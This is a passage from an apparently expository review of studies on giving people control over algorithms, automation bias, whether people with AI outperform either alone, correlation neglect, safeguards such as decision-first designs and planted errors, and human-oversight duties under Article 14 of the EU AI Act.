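Combining the controls added nothing, which is less surprising. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, between 23 and 32 per cent of people refused to use even a model they could adjust. If most of these people would refuse any model, adding a second form of control could change few people's decisions.

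Cheng and Chouldechova tried to repeat the earlier work on output control with participants from the recruitment websites Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and only partly confirmed it. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), a shorter account of the research, also discusses the difficulty of replicating such studies with online crowds. The difference between Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory and online results suggests one reason for this difficulty. If half of an online sample accepts a fixed model anyway, there is less aversion for control to reduce, and a study needs more people to detect its effect.

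### Who selected the variables

People may also care who selected the variables, even if they cannot edit the list. Kornowicz and Thommes let 109 of their 216 participants choose between variables selected by an algorithm, by an expert, or by both together. Each person chose once for the heart cases and once for the football matches:

| Selected by | Heart disease | Football | All 218 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
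| Expert and algorithm together | 46.8% | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| Expert | 36.7% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Algorithm | 16.5% | 23.9% | 20.2% |

The joint method was the most popular in both tasks, although its lead over the expert was not statistically significant for heart disease. People chose the expert significantly more often than the algorithm for heart disease, but not for football.

The researchers assigned the other 107 participants to a method at random. Across both groups, neither the method nor the chance to choose it had a significant effect on how often people switched to the model's answer, despite the preferences described above.

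The six variables were always the same, so the experiment tests only how people respond to a description of the selection, not whether they would notice a better selection. A participant who chose the expert might have wondered why the expert had left out smoking.

The estimates do not rule out a modest effect. Kornowicz and Thommes's coefficients imply that people were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch if an algorithm alone had supposedly selected the variables than if an expert had (95 per cent interval about −11 to +3). People who had a choice of method were about 3 points more likely to switch (interval −4 to +9).

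Other influences were much stronger. A person who was 20 points more confident in her first answer, on a scale of 100, was about 10 percentage points less likely to switch. People also switched more often in the subject where the model was right less often when they disagreed with it. In football, they switched in 38 per cent of disagreements, and the model was right in 69 per cent. In the heart cases, they switched in 54 per cent, and the model was right in 53 per cent.

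Kornowicz and Thommes see a gap between what people say they want and what they do, and cite work by Rabinovitch and colleagues in which people preferred a human adviser but used advice from a human and an algorithm equally. Such preferences and behavior need not conflict. Participants gave up nothing by choosing a method, so a slight preference was enough to determine their choice. When they later had to decide about a patient, they could prefer an expert's selection in principle and still think the model was probably right.

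### Correcting a system's mistakes

Many interactive systems require people to correct the machine so that it can learn, whereas adjusting a forecast or choosing a method is usually optional. Having to correct the machine can make people think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked 153 people online to check a system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. The researchers had planted 18 mistakes among the 90 photographs, which were shown in three rounds of 30.

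One group only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed that the answers would go to the researchers afterwards. The other group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly learned. The researchers had actually fixed the results in advance. Within each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent for some people, fell from 90 to 80 to 70 per cent for others, and stayed at 80 per cent for the rest.

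Participants who corrected the boxes rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the system then improved, but found no sign of this. People noticed whether the system had got better or worse, but their trust at the end did not differ significantly with the direction of change. With about 25 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from visible improvement.

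The researchers suggest that fixing mistakes makes them more memorable. Someone who spends ten seconds redrawing a box would remember that error better than the four photographs that needed no correction. People may also resent having to make corrections. But only the group that made corrections thought the system was learning, so the two groups differed in their beliefs as well as their actions.

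Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the two. Experiment 1 used the same photographs and kept accuracy at 80 per cent. Some people corrected boxes, while others only marked results as right or wrong. In each group, some believed that the system was learning and others did not. The final sample had 107 people.

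In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback in this objective task lowered trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response. Their results section does not support that sentence:

| Effect of correcting boxes on | 2020 experiment (153 people) | 2026 Experiment 1 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | Lower, but not significantly |
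| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant effect |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant effect | More negative (p < 0.05) |

The 2026 paper's abstract probably describes the 2020 experiment. Its wording nearly matches the 2020 abstract, and only the 2020 experiment included a system that improved. None of the three experiments in the 2026 paper varied the system's accuracy, so they could not show what happens "regardless" of improvement. The introduction repeats the error by describing the difference in perceived accuracy as significant.

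The one significant result in Experiment 1 weakly supports the general claim. Its p-value is just under 0.05, and the researchers tested three outcomes. With three independent tests, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is about 14 per cent. In addition, the 2020 experiment found no effect on the same measure.

The second result does not show that the original effect has disappeared, though. For perceived accuracy, the reported test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.057 (the paper gives 0.050). The statistics in both papers imply that correcting boxes lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the second result looks like the same modest effect in a smaller sample. It is also not fully independent, because the researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups, probably about half of the participants.

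Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference to any measure. But when asked whether the system correctly used their feedback, these participants averaged 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Many can't have been convinced, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who firmly believe that a system learns from them.

### Revising a classifier's key words

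Honeycutt and colleagues' other two experiments come closer to testing control over variables. A real but deliberately flawed classifier decided whether short passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and displayed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. One group gave the system no feedback. Another corrected its decisions and rated how relevant the words were. The third group did the same and could also replace the five words with their own.

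Both feedback groups believed the system would learn from them between rounds, but it never changed and was right 80 per cent of the time in every round. The 144 participants in Experiment 2 were online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The 94 in Experiment 3 were computer science students, and the researchers varied the order of the rounds.

Revising the words had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant people thought the words were. This is direct evidence about a weak form of control, because participants could say which words mattered in one passage but could not ban a word from the model, and their choices did nothing. The researchers had also reversed the meaning of three words, so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. Someone who removed "hardware" from the list for one passage could have seen the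 same mistake in a later one. If participants noticed, it did not measurably reduce their trust.

However, the two experiments were too small to rule out an effect like the one with photographs. In the 2020 experiment, correcting boxes lowered trust by about 0.45 standard deviations. With about 48 people per group, Experiment 2 had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of nearly 0.6 between two groups, and Experiment 3, with about 31, a difference of 0.7. (The trust test in Experiment 3 also seems to include ten people whom the researchers had excluded for careless answers.)

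In both experiments, every group thought the system was becoming more accurate, including the people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think it was learning. Control therefore cannot explain the increase in perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's way of reasoning. Consistent with that explanation, participants in Experiment 3 rated its key words as more relevant in the last round than in the first.

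The result for perceived accuracy may have a less interesting explanation. According to the description of the procedure, participants estimated how likely the system was to classify a passage correctly, and they may not have based this estimate only on the round they had just finished. A participant who started with a cautious guess and raised it as she saw more correct answers would produce the same pattern without thinking that the system had changed.

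With the photographs, by contrast, perceived accuracy fell between the first and last rounds of Experiment 1 in all groups, although the system was right 80 per cent of the time throughout. Honeycutt and colleagues describe these trends as changes in trust, but they measured trust only once, at the end. Kornowicz and Thommes measured what people did and found no noticeable change in reliance over 40 cases. Their participants never learned which answers were right, so they had little reason to change.

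Expectations may explain some of the apparent improvement. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) varied whether people saw explanations of a model's decisions and whether they could give it feedback. In all conditions, people expected the model to correct itself, even when they had given it no feedback. If the textbook readers expected the same, they may have seen progress because they were looking for it. But the people checking photographs presumably had similar expectations and saw a decline, perhaps because a box around a tree is too obvious an error to overlook.

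Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that the effects of explanations and feedback depended on each other. When the model was poor, explanations frustrated people who could not respond to them. The results for a better model suggested that designers should ask for detailed feedback only if they also explain the model's decisions. For variable selection, this implies that showing a doctor a bad list she cannot change may be worse than showing her no list. A designer who asks her to edit the list should also show her what each variable does in the model.

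### The illusion of control

People can like having control even when it doesn't improve the outcome. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "illusion of control" for an exaggerated belief in one's influence over an outcome. In one of her experiments, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for more money to sell it than people who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

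In the 1990s, Jeffrey Kottemann, Fred Davis and William Remus looked for the same illusion in decision-support systems. They studied "what-if" analysis, in which a manager enters a tentative decision, such as how many workers to employ next month, sees the consequences the computer calculates, and can then change the numbers and try again. In simulated production planning, people with this tool did no better than people without it, but believed it helped them. In related work, Davis and Kottemann found that people were largely indifferent between what-if analysis and a formula that would have saved them far more money.

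Repeated variable selection works similarly. The reviewer gets a quick, precise response to every change she makes, so she feels that she is influencing the result. In Wu and colleagues' impact study, the rising on-screen score gave people good reason to think their edits were working, but the models did no better on new reviews.

The forecasting experiments only partly fit the idea of an illusion. In Dietvorst and colleagues' fourth experiment, people who could adjust the model freely made larger errors than people who had to use it unchanged, yet were more satisfied. Their satisfaction does not show that they believed anything false, and they were not significantly more confident in their method. Control even seems to have made people more modest about their own forecasts. Those who had used the fixed model expected their own forecasts to have smaller errors than the model's, while those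 who had adjusted it expected the errors to be about equal. Adjusting forecasts may have taught people how hard the task was.

Better evidence of an illusion comes from a study by Parra and Brusilovsky, which Honeycutt and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. People used a system that recommended research papers, and some could adjust its weights. Those with control judged the same recommendations to be more relevant, and tended to accept recommendations immediately after making an adjustment. Of these studies, this one is the most encouraging for designers who hope that control over a model's inputs will make its advice more acceptable, but it is also a reason for caution, because the recommendations were no better.

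### Why the results conflict

Control made people more willing to use forecasts and more favourable towards recommendations, but less trusting of a face detector. It had no clear effect when people revised key words, changed a model's inputs or chose who had selected its variables.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the nature of the task explains the difference. Whether a photograph has a face in a given place is a matter of fact, so giving feedback means correcting the mistakes of a faulty machine. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history book, so giving feedback feels more like teaching the system their own view.

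Forecasting does not fit this explanation well, because a student's rank in a test is as objective as a face. The difference is whether the user can see the mistake at the time. A forecaster who moves a prediction from the 60th to the 65th percentile does not know whether the model was wrong, so she doesn't see an error when she makes the adjustment. The explanation works better if it concerns obvious mistakes instead of objective ones, but it is still unproven, because the photographs and passages differed in other ways. For example, the textbook readers saw reasons for the system's decisions, and the people checking faces did not. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment.

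Variables can be obviously wrong or merely debatable. If a cardiologist finds attendance at cardiac rehabilitation among the predictors of undiagnosed heart disease, she has found a plain mistake. Removing it may well lower her trust in the model, and perhaps it should, because whoever built the model missed a data leak. If she prefers body mass index to weight, she is expressing a view, and being able to do so might make the model more acceptable to her.

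Another explanation is that people value control only when they can see what it does. Honeycutt and colleagues cite older research on human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their views and less if the leader ignored views they had given. They also cite Stumpf and colleagues, who found that users became frustrated when a system did not visibly respond to their feedback. A forecaster sees her adjustment take effect at once, whereas someone who changes a model's inputs may never learn which predictions changed.

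The direct tests give this explanation little support. In the 2020 experiment, people whose corrections seemed to produce a clear improvement did not trust the system significantly more than others. In Experiment 1 of the 2026 paper, whether people believed the system was learning made no difference. But both tests were small, and neither let people trace a particular correction to a particular result. After each round, software for selecting variables could easily show that connection by displaying the old and new predictions for patients the doctor knows.

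The studies also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues found large effects on which forecasts people used, but in their first three experiments they found no notable differences in confidence between people with and without control. Kornowicz and Thommes found clear preferences but no effect on behaviour. Honeycutt and colleagues used only questionnaires, so we do not know whether people who trusted the face detector less would also have used it less. Their trust score averages answers to three statements, one of which is that it is easy to follow what the system does, and a person can agree with that while still thinking the system is unreliable.

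Even the two measures of behaviour capture different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit to a model before they saw any of its forecasts. Kornowicz and Thommes counted how often people gave up their initial answer when the model contradicted it. Control may make people more willing to adopt a model without making them more willing to change their answers. A doctor who has helped select the variables might agree to have the model in her clinic but still overrule it about individual patients as often as she would have without that control.

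The difference in measures therefore explains some of the conflict, but not why Cheng and Chouldechova found, in the same research, that control over algorithms had an effect and control over inputs did not. To settle that, an experimenter would have to let people edit variables, show some of them how their edits changed the predictions, and record both whether they adopted the model and how often they followed it. If half of the people without control adopted the model, about 66 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 23-point rise, the effect that adjustable forecasts had online. Detecting a 10-point rise would take nearly 400 per group.

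## The accuracy of the final decision and safeguards against automation bias

Even if control makes doctors more willing to use a model, patients benefit only if the final decisions are right. That depends on how accurate the model is and on whether the doctor can tell when its advice is wrong.

### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Take again the tool that is right for 90 per cent of patients and the doctor who is right for 75 per cent. With unrelated mistakes, only the tool is right for 22.5 per cent of patients and only the doctor for 7.5 per cent. If she follows a share r of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice when they disagree, her final accuracy in per cent is

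75 + 22.5r − 7.5w

If she follows 90 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice, she is right for 93.75 per cent of patients, which is better than she or the system could do alone.

If the developers then raise the tool's accuracy by five percentage points, to 95 per cent, it is right and she is wrong for 23.75 per cent of patients, while she is right and it is wrong for 3.75 per cent. Its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, because the developers have fixed the obvious ones. If she now follows 90 per cent of the wrong advice as well as 90 per cent of the right advice, her accuracy is 93 per cent, slightly lower than before the tool improved.

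To do better than the tool, she has to save more patients by rejecting wrong advice than she fails by rejecting right advice. This gets harder as the tool improves. With the first tool, a doctor who caught every mistake could reject up to a third of the right advice before doing worse than the tool. With the second, she could reject only 16 per cent.

People can be much better at telling right advice from wrong in one task than in another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same screen and the same AI accuracy, 73 per cent, in several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is less than the 73 per cent they would have reached by copying every answer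 it gave.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared the performance of people using AI with that of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The average difference was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so people using AI did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. People using AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64).

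When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI alone was better, the combination produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. Combinations did worse in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) than in tasks where they created something (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Most medical and lending decisions are choices from a fixed set.

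*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, is an automated meta-analysis that updates itself. Across 171 results, people with AI scored −0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Across 1,955 results, they scored +0.53 against people alone. The −0.35 is lower than the earlier estimate, but the confidence intervals overlap, so we can't safely conclude that combinations are getting worse. If they are, one likely reason is that AI now outperforms people at more tasks.

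Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. The averages also depend on the tasks researchers chose, and most participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figure. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with such feedback.

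| Conditions | Results | g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense, because someone who never learns the outcome cannot discover when a persuasive explanation accompanies a wrong answer. But both positive estimates are compatible with zero, and the larger is based on only 24 results. No study in the set tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may differ from the others in other ways. The re-analysis is a good reason to run that experiment, but it does not overturn the finding that people working with AI have usually done worse than the better of the person alone or the AI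 alone.

In medicine, even the easier comparison, between people using AI and people alone, can be uncertain. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combines 23 studies. Clinicians detected 66 per cent of cancers without AI and 79 per cent with it. They correctly cleared 82 per cent of patients without cancer when working without AI and 87 per cent when using it. The reviewers describe the overall difference as not statistically significant.

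### Agreement with a model one has shaped

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate a patient's risk, and their errors both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average is

(1 + 1 + 2ρ) / 4 = (1 + ρ) / 2

The average has an error variance of 0.6 when the correlation is 0.2 and 0.9 when it is 0.8, so at the higher correlation the model adds very little to what the doctor could do alone.

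Choosing the model's variables can increase the correlation between a person's errors and the model's. Suppose a cardiologist gives smoking too little weight in her own judgments and also removes it from the model. Both estimates will then be too low for smokers. If this shared error has a variance of 0.8 and the rest of each estimate's error is independent with a variance of 0.2, the correlation is 0.8. Averaging the estimates reduces only the independent part, so even if she consulted ten models that also omit smoking, the error variance would stay above 0.8.

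A decision-maker may mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not. If only one of them assesses a patient and raises a flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both raise a flag and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the AI relies on exactly the same evidence as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the chance remains 6.5 per cent. A doctor who wrongly assumed independence might start treating a patient who very probably does not have the disease.

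Control over variables does not always have this effect. A cardiologist who removes attendance at rehabilitation because it leaks the outcome has corrected a fault, and one who adds a laboratory measure that she cannot judge by eye has given the model information she lacks. Combining her estimate with that of a less accurate model can even give a better result. If the model's error variance is 1.5 but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with hers, the plain average of the two estimates has an error variance of about 0.69, compared with 0.9 for the more accurate model whose errors resemble hers.

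To measure this problem, a hospital can ask the cardiologist to estimate the risk for a few hundred past patients before she sees any predictions. The developer then calculates the correlation between her errors and those of each version of the model. If the correlation rises every time she edits the variables, the model is increasingly reproducing her own judgement. Wu and colleagues' impact study could not have detected this, because it scored the edited models alone and did not combine them with the participants' own judgements of the reviews.

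Most experiments on reliance would also miss false confirmation, because it happens when the person and the AI agree, and researchers leave those cases out of their counts, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains.

### The MIT paper on correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of its effect on decisions with AI, by a group at MIT and Northwestern University. MIT publicised the work in November 2026 in a press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

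In their model, a worker makes a yes/no decision. She and the AI each have a number of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. Trust, β, is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight. If she ignores the overlap, the probability that she decides correctly is

Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

where τ_H and τ_A measure how much evidence she and the AI have, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared clues twice.

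A worker with τ_H = 1 is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone. If she fully trusts an AI whose clues overlap 90 per cent with hers, her accuracy falls to 75.1 per cent as the AI's own accuracy rises from 50 to 65 per cent, then returns to 76.0 per cent when the AI's reaches 73.7 per cent. When the AI's accuracy is between 73.7 and about 76.8 per cent, the two together do better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better without her. If the overlap is only 30 per cent, she never does worse than she would alone, and the pair outperforms the AI alone until the AI is right about 86 per cent of the time.

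Overlap therefore strongly affects whether a combination is worth having, but the direct harm from double-counting is small. According to the formula, a worker who doesn't overtrust the AI loses at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. In this model the pair is never less accurate than the weaker of the two, so the press release goes further than the paper when it says that the pair will do worse than either would alone if overlap and neglect are both high.

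The formula also covers only the accuracy of a yes/no decision, and ignoring the overlap between the worker's clues and the AI's may distort her confidence more than her accuracy. Suppose the worker and the AI are equally good, 80 per cent of the AI's clues are familiar to her, and each puts the chance of disease at 80 per cent. If she ignores the overlap, she concludes that the chance is 94 per cent, when the correct figure is 82 per cent. She says "disease" either way, but at 94 per cent she may skip a further test that she would have ordered at 82.

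Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from one of two language models and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| | Workers with AI | AI alone |
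|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Workers were right 61.2 per cent of the time on their own, and AI help raised this by about 21 percentage points on average. Workers helped by GPT-4o still did significantly worse than the model alone, but with Llama the difference was not significant.

To separate neglect from distrust, Kong and colleagues used the two models' different degrees of overlap with the workers' evidence. A worker who accounts for overlap should give less weight to the model that repeats more of her own evidence, while one who ignores overlap gives both models the same weight. The data ruled out complete neglect but could not show how aware workers were of the overlap. Trust was easier to estimate, at 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). By this measure, workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight they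 should have.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about double-counting. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, whereas the model predicts harm at the workers' level of trust only when overlap is above about 0.86. Overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

The estimate of trust also has a weakness. Kong and colleagues calculated the strength of the AI's evidence from how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw one response and did not have that figure. Some of their apparent distrust may be sensible uncertainty about whether the AI usually answered that question correctly.

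The same problem affects a simulation in which a statistical rule chose between the worker's answer and the AI's whenever they differed, using that figure and the worker's stated confidence. For GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent. For Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The workers, unlike the rule, could read the response and judge its reasoning.

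Other researchers have also found that people give AI too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher who studied fact-checkers said most of their errors in using an AI came from overconfidence in their own information. Kong and colleagues point out that undertrusting an AI partly protects workers from double-counting information they share with it. A campaign to raise trust could therefore backfire where much of that information overlaps.

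### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest safeguard is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before the tool shows its own. Her first opinion is then independent of the advice, at least for that patient. But two extra minutes per patient adds up to an hour over 30 patients, and she may defend an answer she has just committed to.

In a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosed written cases with ordinary resources, with an AI that gave its opinion before they gave theirs, or with an AI that gave its opinion afterwards. Compared with ordinary resources, scores were 9.9 points higher when the AI went first and 6.8 points higher when it went second. The difference between the two orders favoured seeing the AI first but was not significant (p = 0.22). The trial compared overall diagnostic scores, which can hide a trade-off. Deciding first might have protected clinicians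 from the AI's mistakes while making them more reluctant to accept its corrections.

The closest test for variables is the slider experiment by Daee and colleagues, in which judging the words independently brought no advantage. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the resulting model, and nobody used the model's predictions to make a decision.

Forming an opinion before seeing the model's prediction also loses some of its value if the decision-maker chose the model's variables, because the prediction then partly reflects her own views.

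### Prompts, waiting times and explanations

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Such measures, usually called cognitive forcing, include delaying the advice or making the user press a button to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If a hospital lets staff choose their own settings, they may switch the safeguard off. The reliability ratings that raised doctors' scores in the trial of behavioural nudges are a gentler version of the same idea and can be read at a glance.

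All of this evidence concerns advice on a final answer. Forced reflection may be better suited to choosing variables, because a reviewer does this only occasionally and each choice affects many patients. A one-minute delay for each of six variables adds six minutes in total, while the same delay before every diagnosis would soon become intolerable.

Explanations are popular with designers, but the evidence that they help is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. Amin and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations help when people also learn the outcomes. A loan officer can do this by studying thousands of past loans, but a cardiologist predicting heart disease over ten years would have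 to practise on old records.

Bauer and colleagues found that explanations that display variables directly made decisions worse in their investment game. A designer who adds such a display should therefore test whether it improves decisions.

### Omitted variables and reasons for changes

To reduce omission errors, which most other safeguards do not address, the software could also list the variables it rejected, with a reason for each, such as "smoking: selected in 45 of 100 runs, no gain in accuracy when added to blood pressure and age". With a thousand candidates, nobody would read the whole list, so the software would have to show the variables that were almost selected and let the reviewer search for the rest.

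Kornowicz and Thommes showed participants the six facts that the heart model ignored, but everyone saw them, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether this helped. It could hurt, because a doctor who sees that the model omits smoking may raise a smoker's estimate and so double-count the part of the effect that the model already captures through other variables. The display should therefore show how much the prediction would change if the model included smoking, which gives her a better basis for an adjustment than knowing only that it was left out.

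Requiring a written reason for each change takes little effort and leaves a record that others can check. The evidence for it is indirect, because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced commission errors in a task with no variables to choose. The requirement usually applies to rejections but not acceptances, which makes it easier to defer to the software. A reviewer in a hurry will accept the variable for "clinic" rather than explain what is wrong with it. It would be better to require reasons for both acceptances and rejections, or for a random sample of all her decisions, and to have a colleague read some of them.

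### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, to keep staff alert and record how many of these images they miss. For the same reasons, a hospital could insert wrong advice into its decision-support system, and a developer could add a meaningless variable to those the machine proposes.

The reasoning behind planting errors among a tool's suggestions is sound, since people check less when mistakes are rare. If 2 per cent of the tool's suggestions are wrong and the hospital plants errors in another 3 per cent, a doctor who looks for mistakes will find them more than twice as often. Planted errors also let the hospital measure how well doctors check, because it knows where it put them.

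The experiments with aircraft and school marks show how often people accept planted bad advice, but they don't show whether planting it regularly makes people accept less of it. Nobody should plant a wrong diagnosis for a real patient without a reliable way to withdraw it before anyone acts on it, so using old cases is safer. The face-detection experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues suggests that people who keep correcting mistakes will trust the system less, and they may start rejecting good advice.

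Error rates are also harder to measure when the planted errors are variables, because each reviewer sees so few of them. If a reviewer accepts two of ten planted variables, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true acceptance rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. A radiologist could work through a hundred planted cases in about a month, but a hospital that reviews its variables twice a year would have to combine results from many reviewers to get a useful estimate. That estimate would describe the group rather than any one reviewer.

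### Training

Training can teach people where a particular AI tends to fail. In an experiment that MIT News reported in 2022, only half of the people who received such training formed an accurate picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. That half answered 63 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 57 per cent for people who saw the AI's answers without training. This difference may overstate the benefit of training, because people who learn the lessons well may be better at the task anyway. A fair comparison would include everyone who was trained. Even the successful learners did not always follow the rules they had learned.

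A later method, described in MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, finds the kinds of cases where a user trusts the AI too much or too little, describes them as rules in plain language, and builds exercises around them. This is more promising than general training in evaluating AI output. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed such training, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores.

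These programmes teach people when to accept a final answer. A course on variables would need different exercises, such as finding the predictor that leaks the outcome or guessing which proxy will replace a rejected variable. Leaks and proxies recur from one dataset to the next, so these skills may transfer better than knowledge of a single model's weak spots, which goes out of date when the developers retrain the model.

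### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop a high-risk AI system or market it under their name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to those risks.

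Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
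- intervene in its operation or stop it

Paragraph 5 adds that when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

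These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

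Article 14 is mainly about control over the output. A loan officer must be able to overrule a credit score, but paragraph 4 does not entitle her to remove postcode from the model. A bank that retrains a purchased model with different variables may take on the provider's duties, because under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system is considered its provider. A bank might therefore sensibly let staff propose changes to variables and leave the retraining to the supplier.

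*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what the Act's reference to automation bias can require in law. Providers must enable awareness of the bias, which is a much weaker duty than preventing it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a duty aimed mainly at providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they expect awareness to be hard to enforce. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk itself, and propose that the Act's supporting technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI.

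The experiments support their doubts about awareness. The airline pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert said in interviews that they were sure they would never do so. A warning in the manual would satisfy a narrow reading of the duty but probably change very little. A provider can do more through the interface, for example by putting the contrary evidence next to the advice. But it cannot control whether a bank gives each officer 20 applications a day or 200, and an officer with 200 may have no time to look at that evidence.

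The more basic objection is that the power to intervene does not show that oversight works. If a loan officer has not overruled a score for a year, the scores may have been accurate or she may have stopped reading the files. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* makes the related criticism that Article 14 and the risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, call for human oversight without examining how AI affects the decisions of the people who provide it.

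AI Frontiers also warns against judging people and AI by their average performance. Suppose a tool raises doctors' accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent for the 98 per cent of patients with common conditions, but cuts it from 80 to 40 per cent for the 2 per cent with rare ones. Average accuracy rises to about 85 per cent, so a regulator who sees only that figure will approve of the tool even though it halves doctors' accuracy for patients with rare conditions.

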